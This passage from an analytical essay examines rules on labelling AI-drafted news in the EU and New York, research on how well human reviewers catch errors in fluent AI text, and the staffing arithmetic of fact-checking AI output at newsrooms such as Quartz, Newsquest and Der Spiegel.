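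Newspapers can use their existing procedures, but those were developed for copy that people wrote. A desk editor traditionally doesn't verify every sentence, because she can rely on a reporter who spoke to the sources and kept notes. If a newspaper applies the same procedures to an AI draft, it may skip the verification that the reporter used to do. The editor assumes that someone earlier in the process knows where each claim came from, but nobody knows where the invented fine came from.

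The guidelines let media providers rely on existing processes, but they also make fact-checking a minimum requirement of human review. The most sensible way to reconcile these provisions is that a newspaper needs no new process if its existing one actually fact-checks AI copy. A newsroom that followed Oregon Public Broadcasting's verification policy would meet that standard. An EU publisher that adopted Poynter's looser template should expect to label at least the chatbot responses it publishes without prior review.

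The Code also defines the scope of its labelling commitments loosely. They apply to public-interest text that has had no human review *and* for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this would free a newspaper from labelling an article that nobody had reviewed, because the newspaper always holds editorial responsibility. The Act exempts text from labelling only if it has had human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Signatories can't rely on the Code's looser wording, because a voluntary code doesn't override the Act.

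### Could an authority detect a nominal review?

Suppose a national authority receives a complaint that a news website is publishing AI drafts without checking or labelling them. If the site has the kind of policy the Code requires of publishers outside the established media, the authority can compare the site's staffing with its output. Two reviewers working eight-hour shifts have 960 minutes between them. If the site published 480 AI-drafted articles that day, they had two minutes for each, which is not enough to read an article and verify its contents.

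Arithmetic like this would expose a content farm but not the regional newspaper, where an editor might spend ten minutes on one item and ten seconds on the next and still have a respectable daily average. Publishing software often logs when someone opens and approves a draft. A gap of four seconds would be strong evidence against the newspaper, but a gap of ten minutes would prove little, because the editor might have spent it on the phone about something else.

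The authority could also ask where a particular claim came from. If nobody at the newspaper can produce a source for the fine, the fact-check either failed or never took place. One unsupported claim doesn't show which, since careful reviewers miss errors too. A run of them would be much stronger evidence that no check took place. Asking for sources won't catch an unreviewed article that happens to be accurate, because nobody is likely to complain about it.

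A record of each review would make the authority's work easier, but there is a serious press-freedom argument against requiring one. A thorough record would list the people an editor called, the documents she consulted and the accusations she cut for lack of proof. An official investigating a missing label could use it to identify a confidential source or learn what the newspaper planned to print. A government could also open an investigation whenever a newspaper published something critical. Bontcheva and colleagues include a clause protecting media freedom, editorial independence and journalistic sources in the same commitment that waives individual records.

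Mandatory records might not reveal much anyway. An editor who approves text without reading it can tick a "facts checked" box just as quickly, and the newspaper then has a document that makes a nominal review look real.

These are good reasons not to give officials routine access to newsroom files, but weaker reasons for a newspaper to keep no records at all. It could hold its own records and disclose them only under an order that protected its sources. An honest publisher may want such records, because without them it will struggle to prove that it reviewed the content.

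For now, enforcement will depend heavily on complaints. Signatories to the Code commit to investigating well-supported reports of missing labels and correcting them without undue delay. But readers who see no label can't easily tell that AI wrote the text, so they have little reason to report it.

### New York's bill: first review and a label, then only a label

New York's legislature began with a stricter approach. The New York State Assembly's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in news act* (2025), known as the FAIR News Act, would have required a label on news substantially created by generative AI, even if a human had reviewed it. It would also have required a human worker to review any news content that AI had created "in whole or in material part" before publication, with the authority to approve, deny or modify it.

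The sponsors still described the bill this way in February 2026. In the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026), they promised review by a human employee with editorial control, disclosure to staff about AI use, and protection for journalists' sources. The bill that the legislature passed in June, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), as amended, contains none of these and requires only the label. An intermediate Senate text had already dropped the review duty, and the last round of amendments added enforcement. The attorney general could issue subpoenas and seek an injunction, and a court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

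The bill exempts content eligible for copyright registration. US copyright requires a human author, so text generated entirely by a model doesn't qualify. But Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, points out that the US Copyright Office will register works made with AI assistance or containing some AI-generated material. He expects the exemption to cover many news stories.

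Europe's exemption depends on whether a person checked the text, while New York's depends on whether a person contributed enough creative expression. Checking facts is not authorship, however much work it takes. A text that a person only fact-checked could therefore be exempt in Europe, if the publisher holds editorial responsibility, but not in New York.

| What the editor did with the AI draft | Label in the EU? | Label under the New York bill? |
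|---|---|---|
| Skimmed it, shortened the headline and approved it | Yes | Probably |
| Checked every claim and changed nothing | No | Probably |
| Rewrote most of the sentences but checked no facts | Probably | Probably not |

The European test is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the invented fine is real. A thorough rewrite could improve the sentence about the fine and leave it just as false. New York's test is more useful for finding out whether a person wrote the article, though neither test shows exactly that.

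Press-freedom groups object to the New York bill on constitutional grounds. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quoted in Ethics and Journalism's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), argues that the bill forces news organisations to print the government's preferred message. He also worries that a court could stop publication with an injunction. The free-speech group FIRE warned that the bill could discourage critical coverage of the officials who would enforce it.

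Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, which laws that compel speech rarely survive. He cites *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*, in which the Supreme Court protected a newspaper's choice of what to print. He also considers the word "substantially" too vague, because a newsroom can't tell how much AI help would trigger the duty. The copyright exemption doesn't remove his worry about intrusion, because the attorney general could still investigate how journalists produced a story to decide whether the exemption applied.

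The European rule carries a similar risk, and in one respect a greater one. To decide whether an article needed a label, a European official would have to ask how the newspaper checked it, which leads more directly to the newspaper's sources than asking who wrote it, as a New York official would have to.

Supporters of the bill reply that voluntary standards have no force. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the main American union for newspaper journalists, told Ethics and Journalism that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and don't have to follow them. His complaint also applies to the European Code, which lets media companies rely on their own procedures. But the bill he supports would enforce only the promise to disclose AI use, not the promise to check the text.

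Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill. On 4 November it was one of 388 bills awaiting her decision, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a statement by the consumer group NYPIRG urging her to approve it.

On 20 November Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required generative AI platforms to warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that two legislators introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues. Hochul objected that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach" and would have covered artistic work that nobody takes as fact, which might have violated free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act is narrower because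 it applies only to news media, but her free-speech concern could weigh more heavily against it because it regulates what news organisations print.

### What readers learn from a label, or from no label

An AI label shows readers where a text came from. Bontcheva and colleagues state that it is not meant to show whether the content is trustworthy. The exemption, however, depends on fact-checking, which matters a great deal to trustworthiness. But readers of an exempt article are not told that anyone checked it, and it looks the same to them as an article written by a reporter.

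The Commission tested designs for an official EU icon on people in several member states, measuring whether they noticed, understood and trusted it. People noticed all the designs, but those with a plain word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear. Participants said explicit wording made it clearer what AI had done. The EU therefore offers one icon reading "AI generated", another reading "AI modified", and a basic version that publishers can add their own text to. It has no standard icon for an article that AI wrote and a person checked.

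Those tests can help a publisher design a label. But they compared ways of disclosing AI use, so they can't show how readers respond when an editor's review has removed the disclosure, or when a publisher adds a line saying that an editor checked the text. Testing that would mean showing people the same articles, some accurate and some containing errors, with different combinations of labels and review statements, and measuring whether readers became better at telling which articles were accurate. A line such as "reviewed by our editors" might make readers trust everything more, including errors such as the invented fine.

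Luca Cian and colleagues link AI disclosure to a loss of trust. If that loss also occurs in Europe, a newspaper loses some trust by labelling AI content but loses nothing by claiming human review, unless someone investigates. Newspapers with the fewest editors are the most tempted to make that claim without doing the review.

Readers may also overestimate human involvement, as many did in the byline study that PsyPost reported. Someone who reads the roofing item without a label has even more reason to assume that a person took part. If they know about Article 50(4), they might reasonably infer that a person either wrote the item or checked its facts. Neither is true here, and the missing label makes the sentence about the fine more believable than it would have been before the rule.

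A publisher could avoid misleading readers by disclosing more than the law requires. It could label the article as AI-generated and state exactly what a person checked, for example that an editor compared every figure with the council's press release. Readers would learn more from this than from the EU icon or a general promise of editorial review. The statement is also riskier for the publisher, because anyone with the press release can check whether it is true.

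## How well reviewers catch errors in fluent machine text

The European exemption assumes that someone who checks a text will find its errors. A reviewer's catch rate, the share of a text's errors that she flags before publication, measures how well this assumption holds. The newspaper publishes the errors she misses. A false alarm is a true statement that she flags as doubtful.

Suppose a newspaper editor reviews 100 AI-drafted items containing 1,000 individual claims that can be checked against a source. Twenty are false. She flags 12 of those, along with 49 true claims that sound wrong to her. Her catch rate is 60%, her false-alarm rate is 5% (49 of the 980 true claims), and the newspaper prints the eight false claims she missed.

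False alarms matter because an editor who flagged every claim would catch every error but never publish anything. In this example, she has to look into 61 claims, about four in five of which turn out to be true. If a better model halves the number of false claims and she reviews as well as before, only about one flag in nine will be right. As the tool improves, checking a flagged claim becomes less likely to reveal an error, although each remaining falsehood may do as much harm as before.

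A newspaper can't work out its catch rate from its corrections column, because errors nobody noticed don't appear there. Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors and counting how many reviewers miss.

### Why attentive people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Much of the early research concerned pilots. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues asked volunteers to monitor an automated engine-monitoring system while doing two other flight tasks by hand. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the system caught nearly all the failures.

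In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that had followed. They concluded that people grow complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't fix it. That fits an editor with eleven items waiting and a tool that has been right all week. But the cockpit experiments probably understate her difficulty, because a pilot can see the failure by looking at the right dial, while an editor can't tell whether the sentence about the fine is wrong just by reading it.

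Attention also declines over time. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches by having people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours. It moved in small steps and occasionally made a double jump, and people missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. Editing is less monotonous and editors can take breaks, so Mackworth's figures are not a reliable guide to when an editor will tire. The evidence from newsrooms is testimony. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, says in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that going over AI-assisted copy with a "fine-tooth comb" is causing fatigue, and Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted copy staff must review.

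People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with cluttered pictures resembling airport baggage scans. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They had learned that most pictures contained no target, so they gave up sooner.

This rare-error effect is the most worrying of these findings for newsrooms, because it implies that a more accurate model could lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors. It is uncertain how much of the effect carries over to reading. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that it largely disappeared once observers could take back their last answer, which suggests that some of the misses were hasty keystrokes. Wolfe's group then reported that it persisted in harder, more realistic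 searches even when people could correct themselves. An editor can always go back to a paragraph, but she needs a reason to, and a queue of work discourages it.

Fluent prose provides few such reasons. Psychologists have known since 1981 that when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. The wrong name fits the sentence well enough for readers to miss it. An invented fine fits a story about a building contractor just as well, and the editor doesn't already know the right answer. Sadi and colleagues' tests suggest that the model's tone gives her little warning either.

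### Following an AI that is wrong on purpose

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it in three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and online. Including a small additional online sample, 1,372 people took part.

Participants were given seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to AI could ask a chatbot running GPT-4o about the puzzle as often as they liked, or not at all. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

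In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected about one wrong answer in five, which is the experiment's closest measure of a catch rate.

That figure exaggerates the harm, because many of the same people would have fallen for the tempting answer without help. A more informative comparison is with the group who worked alone, who got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

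The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for those who worked alone, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. If editors react the same way, an editor's confidence in a draft won't show whether she has checked it.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure reduced their overall accuracy, but it didn't clearly make them follow wrong advice more often. They followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people with no time limit. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, however, people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and then find the right one. They did both only 6.2% of the time when they had consulted a faulty chatbot.

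Payment and feedback together helped people catch more of the chatbot's errors. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because everyone in the group got both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

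These numbers may not apply to an editor. She is checking a finished draft, whereas the participants asked for help with a problem they had to solve. The puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, but the contractor's record isn't in the roofing draft. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any newspaper would tolerate, and the rare-error effect suggests that people would be less alert to errors from a more accurate tool. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild".

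### Tests on doctors, teachers and a few journalists

Hardly anyone has planted errors in AI-written news copy and measured how many of them working editors catch. In the closest experiment, Biro and colleagues (2025; design summarised in the PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, much as an editor handles an item in a queue.

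According to the medical reference service epocrates, in a simulation with 20 doctors, between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. If those numbers apply to each erroneous draft, the catch rate was between 25% and 35%. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. The sample is small, and doctors may take more care with real patients. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so the errors were not especially rare.

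A much larger experiment isolated the effect of knowing that a machine did the work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. The mark was wrong in both versions of the exercise. The pupil had four of five answers correct in one version, for a fair mark of 8, and only one correct in the other, for a fair mark of 2.

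The researchers had already labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers only had to add up the score. Even so, teachers who saw a colleague's overly harsh mark ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 3 points if they had left it unchanged. Labelling the mark as AI-generated increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22%, in a regression, though the plain averages differed by only 0.20 points. For overly generous marks, the label made no statistically significant difference.

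In both versions, teachers rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague, but they still corrected its harsh marks less. An editor who says she distrusts AI may not check it more closely. The result also suggests that telling editors which drafts came from a model could have no effect, or even backfire with some kinds of error.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into more and less sensitive groups. The physicians trusted the classification and didn't override it, even though they had evidence against it. In a second experiment, the treatment did nothing for anyone, and they failed to notice that too. The task involved learning from results rather than reading, so it bears on editing only indirectly.

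*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) describes five student journalists who spent 14 weeks using an AI tool to turn news articles into scripts for short videos, with a faculty member as their editor. The students reported rewriting about half of the generated text. But they often accepted overly positive language and meaningless phrases, and so did two professional television journalists in a shorter companion study. Wang and colleagues think the journalists deferred to the tool because making social media videos was new to them. The editor's criticism was essential to finding the errors. The researchers did not plant errors or calculate a catch rate, and most of the faults they describe concern the quality of the script, so the study can't show how often an editor would miss an invented fact.

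Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran about 186,000 newspaper articles published in the summer of 2025 through an AI detector, which flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers then manually reviewed 100 articles the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second.

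All of those errors had survived whatever review the newspapers carried out. Russell and colleagues conclude that human revision is not correcting them, which goes a little far because nobody outside the newsrooms knows whether a person reviewed the articles at all, or how many errors an editor had already removed. Small local papers also use AI more than large ones, so thinner staffing might explain part of the gap. Even reviewers who know the story can miss errors. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that journalists at the newspaper group McClatchy missed a mistake in an AI-generated version of their own article.

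### Whether judgement moves to the model

Some researchers think counting missed errors leaves out a larger change. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue in *FAccT-Checked* that editorial authority is moving from journalists to language models, though nobody decided that it should. They divide that authority into the right to decide what to publish, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome. In their account, journalists keep the responsibility but have less control over how the text is produced.

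They describe the process as gradual. A model writes in the newspaper's own style, down to phrases like "according to sources". That style normally indicates that an editor has already checked the copy, so people in the newsroom assume the draft meets the newspaper's standards. The draft's angle also becomes the starting point, and rejecting it can take more effort than writing the item from scratch. The journalist ends up checking the text instead of writing it. If the tool also gives reasons for its choices, such as a note that its sources "ensure balance", she may feel that she has understood and approved a decision she never examined.

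If this is right, the editor takes on responsibility by approving the text, even as the substantive choices shift to the software. In the roofing case, the mention of the contractor's record came from the model, and the editor decided only how long the headline should be.

Most of this is theory. Sorrentino and colleagues' narrative review draws on 209 sources from journalism studies, computing and related fields, and they accept that other reviewers might organise the same literature differently. They do cite studies that found journalists adapting their work to suit an algorithm they knew was unreliable, and experts producing fewer new insights when software had already filled in suggestions. They also point to the growing number of newsrooms that use AI for writing, but this shows only that the tools are popular, because a newsroom can use a model every day and still overrule it whenever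 it matters.

Newspapers were rewriting press releases and agency copy long before language models, and those texts also came with an angle and a selection of facts, so it is unclear what a model's influence on editors should be compared with. An editor who accepts the model's angle may have surrendered her judgement or may simply agree with it, and an approval log doesn't show which. Researchers could test the draft's influence by giving editors drafts of the same story with randomly assigned angles and measuring how often the published version kept the assigned angle. If editors given only a press release chose different angles from those given a draft, the draft would have influenced the choice.

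### When people do catch the errors

Reviewers do best when they already know what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician can check a note against her memory of the appointment, and a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense. A reporter who attended a council meeting can check an AI summary of it in a similar way, but an editor who has only the summary can't.

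In simulations covered by the same review, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, though few studies measure editing time.

People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they were overconfident about their own evidence. But they also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. The same reviewer might dispute the AI's prediction on a claim she has an opinion about, then approve the next claim with little checking because the AI's confidence is high. Telling her to "be more sceptical of AI" would not obviously improve both decisions.

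How people and AI divide the work also seems to matter. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of assessing whether published social science research could be reproduced. Teams of people with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without it. Checking research is slow, specialist work, very different from editing a queue of news stories. Still, the result favours having a person direct the check and use the software over having a person confirm the software's verdict.

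Software can be a strong reviewer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because different systems missed different errors. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the results don't show how many error-free sentences an editor using these tools would have to investigate to find those errors.

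All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. According to the healthcare review, omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. An editor who checks every sentence of the roofing item against the press release will find the fine that the model invented. But if the model had instead left out the council's statement that the roof was late and over budget, every sentence could pass her check.

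## Fact-checking capacity and the volume of AI output

An editor can find the invented fine in about five minutes by comparing the roofing item with the council's press release. Checking all twelve items this way would take her an hour. Even then, she would know only that the drafts match the releases, which can themselves contain errors, such as the wrong cost for the council's roof.

### What a full fact-check involves

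A checker first splits the text into checkable claims, single statements that someone can test against a source. The sentence about the fine contains at least four: that there was a fine, that this contractor paid it, that he paid it in 2023, and that the reason was safety breaches. The checker then traces each claim to its source and contacts the people the article quotes or describes. If someone disputes a claim, the checker looks for better evidence, rewords the claim or cuts it.

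The New Yorker set up a fact-checking department after a 1927 profile described the poet Edna St Vincent Millay's father, a schoolteacher, as a stevedore. McIntosh (2025), who now heads the department, describes its methods in *Trust is a fragile plant*. Writers hand over their sources, and checkers read the documents and do their own research on complicated subjects. Unless there is a good reason not to, they also contact every person and organisation in the article. They want to know how each source got the information, since an eyewitness is worth more than someone passing on a rumour. If the accounts still conflict, the checker may add "according to" or print both versions.

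Canby, then head of the magazine's fact-checking department, says in his 2002 lecture *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker* that checkers began to insist on seeing writers' notes only after Jeffrey Masson's libel case ended in 1994. Checkers go over the information in a quotation with the person quoted but never read the quotation back, because people who dislike how they sound tend to deny having meant it. Notes can also be wrong, so checkers prefer to both see the notes and call the source.

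Most facts are easy to check, according to McIntosh, but some articles take enormous work. Canby and a colleague spent two months checking excerpts from Neil Sheehan's Vietnam book *A Bright Shining Lie*, and had to go to Sheehan's house to use his 25 filing cabinets of papers. Poynter's *New Yorker sent Scientologists 971 fact-checking queries* reports that the magazine assigned five checkers to an article about the Church of Scientology, and that the writer and a team from the magazine met the church's lawyers and others for eight hours. The magazine's fact-checking department had eight checkers before the 1990s, sixteen in 2010 and thirty by 2025, almost all of them full-time.

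With an AI draft, a checker runs into trouble at the start, because there are no notes for anything the model added.

### Der Spiegel's seventy checkers and Claas Relotius

The German weekly *Der Spiegel* had an even larger department. In a 2010 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, two of its staff said that seventy people checked facts there. Each specialised in a subject, and the checker for medical stories had worked as a doctor. They spent roughly Monday to Wednesday helping writers with research, and Thursday and Friday checking their articles.

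Spiegel's fact-checkers made 1,153 corrections to a single issue, according to a 2008 University of Hamburg paper cited in Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team*. If all 70 checkers worked two eight-hour days on that issue, they spent 1,120 hours, or about one hour per correction. This is only a rough estimate, because some of them worked part-time and the staff and correction counts come from different years. Still, the figures suggest how much specialists correct in copy that professional reporters consider finished, and how long that takes. For online articles, the checkers sometimes had only about 30 minutes, so they prioritized details such as names, dates and quotations.

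*Der Spiegel*'s fact-checking department failed to stop Claas Relotius, a prize-winning reporter who wrote or contributed to about sixty articles for the magazine and its website before it exposed him in December 2018. In *The shock*, Fehrle recalls that the commission she served on found that almost all of his texts were wrong or completely invented. The commission's final report, Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), lists the department's failure to find errors that might have exposed him among the causes.

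Relotius worked hard to deceive the checkers. He sent them after minor details and told them not to bother with other passages, which he said came from the local police. When nobody could verify a scene, he said he had watched it himself or seen the files there. His colleague Juan Moreno eventually warned a checker about an article he and Relotius had written together about a militia at the Mexican border. The checker answered that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. Moreno then travelled to the United States at his own risk and found two of the men in the article, who told him they had never met Relotius.

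Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute told the Bangor Daily News (2018) that this kind of checking can find inaccuracies but isn't designed to catch deliberate fabrication. That excuses some of the failure, but in 2015 a reader found errors in one Relotius story with a simple Google search and emailed the details to the editors, and nobody replied. The German Times asks how more than sixty checkers missed a mistake about a distance in his report from Fergus Falls, Minnesota.

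The department's reputation also made other people less careful. Journalists at the magazine's television arm discovered that a boy in one of Relotius's stories had a different name and was in a different prison from the one in the article. They did not pursue it, partly because they assumed the checkers had already checked the story.

A checker should find a language model's inventions more easily than those of Relotius, because the model doesn't charm its colleagues or forge emails to cover its tracks. Relotius could also say he had been at the scene, which nobody can say of a model, and the checker felt obliged to believe him. If a draft mentions a fine that isn't in the press release and the reporter can't produce another source, the editor can delete the sentence. But she has to get to that sentence first, without the seventy people *Der Spiegel* had reading its copy.

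### Daily newspapers and Maier's error count

Time pioneered the use of dedicated fact-checkers to review articles before publication, but most checking departments were still at magazines. Daily newspapers expected reporters to check their own work, and copy editors caught some remaining errors while correcting the language and writing headlines. Many newspapers later cut their copy desks, and The New York Times dissolved its stand-alone desk in 2017. McIntosh notes that the United States lost more than a quarter of its working journalists between 2008 and 2020.

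The best-known measure of the errors newspapers missed was published in 2005 by Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon. He sent articles to the people cited in them and asked what was wrong, a method dating from 1936. According to the European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006), he sent out 4,800 articles from 14 newspapers. Maier's table, which Stray reproduces, covers 3,287 stories, presumably the ones for which someone replied. The sources found errors in 61% of these stories, and the average was 1.36 errors per story. American studies between 1936 and 1999 had found errors in 41% to 60% of stories.

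The 61% includes subjective complaints, for example about what a reporter chose to emphasise. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that the share falls to nearly half when only factual errors are counted. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl put it at 48%. Their repeat studies found 52% for Italian regional newspapers and 60% for Swiss ones. Maier found that newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of the flawed articles, according to History News Network's *Study*.

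People quoted in an article can reliably judge whether it gets their job titles and words right, but they are less reliable on the rest of it, and some will call a fair but unflattering sentence an error. The study also predates most of the job cuts. Even so, it shows that edited human copy can't be assumed to be error-free.

Maier's result is a share of stories, so comparing it with an AI model's error rate requires converting it to a share of claims. If 48% of stories have at least one factual error, each story contains ten checkable claims, and errors fall on those claims at random, then about 6.3% of published claims are wrong. With thirty claims per story, the figure would be about 2.2%.

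### Fifty-two articles in one day

The time a newsroom needs for checking depends on three numbers:

Hours needed = articles × claims per article × minutes per claim ÷ 60

Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026. He estimated that the reporter produced about 20,000 words a day, most of them rewritten from other sources with heavy use of AI.

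Someone who publishes 52 articles in an eight-hour day has about nine minutes for each, from choosing the story to publishing it. Reading 20,000 words once, at 240 words a minute, takes 83 minutes. If each article contains ten claims and each claim takes three minutes to check, checking alone takes 26 hours. At those rates, a full-time checker would get through 16 articles a day, so this one byline's output would require more than three checkers.

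The ten claims per article and three minutes per claim are assumptions. The articles average about 385 words, which could easily contain twenty claims, and the time per claim depends on what the checker has to do. The table gives the hours needed to check 52 articles.

| Claims per article | 30 seconds each (source already open) | 3 minutes each (source must be found) | 10 minutes each (someone must be phoned) |
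|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 hours | 13 hours | 43 hours |
| 10 | 4.3 hours | 26 hours | 87 hours |
| 20 | 8.7 hours | 52 hours | 173 hours |

The left-hand column is the fairest one for a site that mostly rewrites existing articles. With the original open beside the draft, one person could compare ten claims in each of 52 articles in a day and have under four hours left for the rest of the job. That workload would be exhausting but possible. However, the comparison would show only that Quartz had copied its sources correctly. If the original named the wrong company, the rewrite would repeat the error and still pass the check.

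These sums can't prove that nobody checked the articles, since other people at Quartz may check them and the reporter may work longer than eight hours. But they show that one person can't have found an independent source for every claim in eight hours. The site was already producing a lot of AI copy under its previous owner. Roush (2025) reports in *AI-generated articles appearing on Quartz* that the site's AI byline had 22 articles on one day in January 2025 by the time a journalist counted. At ten claims per article and three minutes per claim, checking those would have taken 11 hours.

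### Newsrooms with more people per article

Newsquest, a large British regional publisher, works much like the newspaper in the roofing case. According to Maher, in *Newsquest now employing 36 'AI-assisted reporters'*, it had seven AI-assisted reporters at the end of 2023. They put a press release into one box, and an AI-written story appears in another. Their job includes checking the story's facts and quotations.

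Checking is much easier with the source next to the draft. Suppose a reporter takes five minutes to check an item's ten claims against the press release, at 30 seconds each, and ten minutes to do the other work on it. She can then publish 32 items in an eight-hour day. If she also makes a ten-minute phone call for each item to ask whether the release is right, she can publish 19. These figures are illustrative, not Newsquest's output. They suggest that a newsroom can catch a model's inventions while publishing at quite high volume, but that it loses a large part of the extra output if it also tries to catch the council's own errors.

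Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes a Norwegian system in which AI contributes to more than 200 stories a day and a human checks every one. If each story had ten claims and each claim took three minutes to check, 200 stories would take 100 hours, or more than a full working day for twelve people. Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen, argues that checking is quick for whoever did the reporting. A reporter who attended a council meeting, for example, has little to look up. At 30 seconds per claim, the total falls to about 17 hours, which a large newsroom could divide among dozens of reporters without much trouble.

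This gives some support to an arrangement that many journalists dislike. The Columbia Journalism Review describes how Chris Quinn, the editor of Cleveland.com, introduced an "AI rewrite desk" and celebrated it in a letter to readers. In response, a HuffPost editor wrote that anyone who encouraged "removing writing from reporters' workloads" should resign. The critics have good arguments about craft and training, but a reporter who gathered the facts herself can check the finished draft faster than the roofing editor could.

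AI can also help a newsroom without adding many articles. *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) mentions a tool at the publisher Reach that found a local story on page 33 of a 35-page planning document. A reporter can check that find by reading the page. The sixfold gain in the headline is a claim by The Independent's chief executive about economic productivity, so it needn't mean six times as many articles. If it did, an editor who had spent two hours a day on checking would need twelve to check them all at the same pace.

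At the other extreme, some newsrooms have hardly any staff. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* (2026) covers a company whose software lets one person run a local news operation by automating the writing, publishing and marketing. At three minutes per claim, that person could check about 16 articles a day if she did nothing else. Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026) looks at five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI agents to report, edit and publish. Some publishers also use software to check facts, which removes the limit on hours. But it also removes the person whose approval is supposed to matter, and the European Commission's guidelines would not count it as human review.

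### Whether better models make up for more articles

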